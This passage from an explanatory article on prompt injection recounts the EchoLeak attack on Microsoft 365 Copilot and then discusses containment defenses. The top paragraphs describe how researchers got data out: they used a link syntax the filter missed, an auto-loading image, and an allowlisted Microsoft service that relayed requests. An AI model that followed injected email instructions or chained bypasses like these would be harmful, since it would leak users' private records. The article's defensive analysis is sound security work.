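- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. The researchers found a less common way of writing links that this filter did not recognize. They also used an image instead of an ordinary link, because a browser loads images automatically and the employee wouldn't have to click.
- The browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses, so it refused to contact the attacker's server. The researchers found a Microsoft service on the list that would contact the server for them.

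Besides the classifier's failure, the attack needed a link filter that missed some forms of link and an approved service that passed on requests to outside addresses. Closing either of these two gaps would have stopped the information from leaving by this route. Both were also easier to close than the gap in the classifier. For example, a developer can list every way of writing a link, which isn't possible for the ways of wording an instruction.

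The case also shows why it is risky to assume that several controls will fail independently. The researchers found a way past each control, then combined the bypasses. According to Ravia, no setting available to customers would have stopped the attack.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, dates the discovery to January 2025. The public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), appeared on June 11 and rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no one had exploited it in real attacks and customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

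Ravia argues that the clearest warning sign was an outside email directing the model to information beyond the email itself. A guardrail could look for that instead of suspicious wording. Aim's product does this, so the company had a commercial interest in the argument. Ravia reports no test of how well the method works.

### Limiting what a missed attack can do

Microsoft (2025) says its defenses combine prevention, detection and measures that limit the impact of a successful attack, such as asking users for consent and blocking known ways of leaking data. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft recommends designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

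The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also said publicly that prompt injection can be contained but not solved, according to Damianakis and Psounis. The reason, which David C gave in the centre's comparison with SQL injection, is that models don't inherently separate data from instructions. If a company can't ensure that its model will ignore an injection, it has to control what happens when the model follows one.

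If a company faces 10 attacks a day and its detector has a recall of 90%, one attack a day reaches the model, or about 365 a year. Even if only 2% of those worked, the company would have about seven successful attacks a year. A better detector would reduce that number, at least until attackers adapted, but it would not reduce the damage from each successful attack.

For the accounts-payable assistant, the developer could allow the email tool to send only to addresses the company already has on file. The command in the fourth paragraph would then fail even if every detector missed it. An attacker who had taken over the supplier's mailbox could still have the records sent there, because that address is on file. The application would therefore also have to check that the records concern only that supplier.
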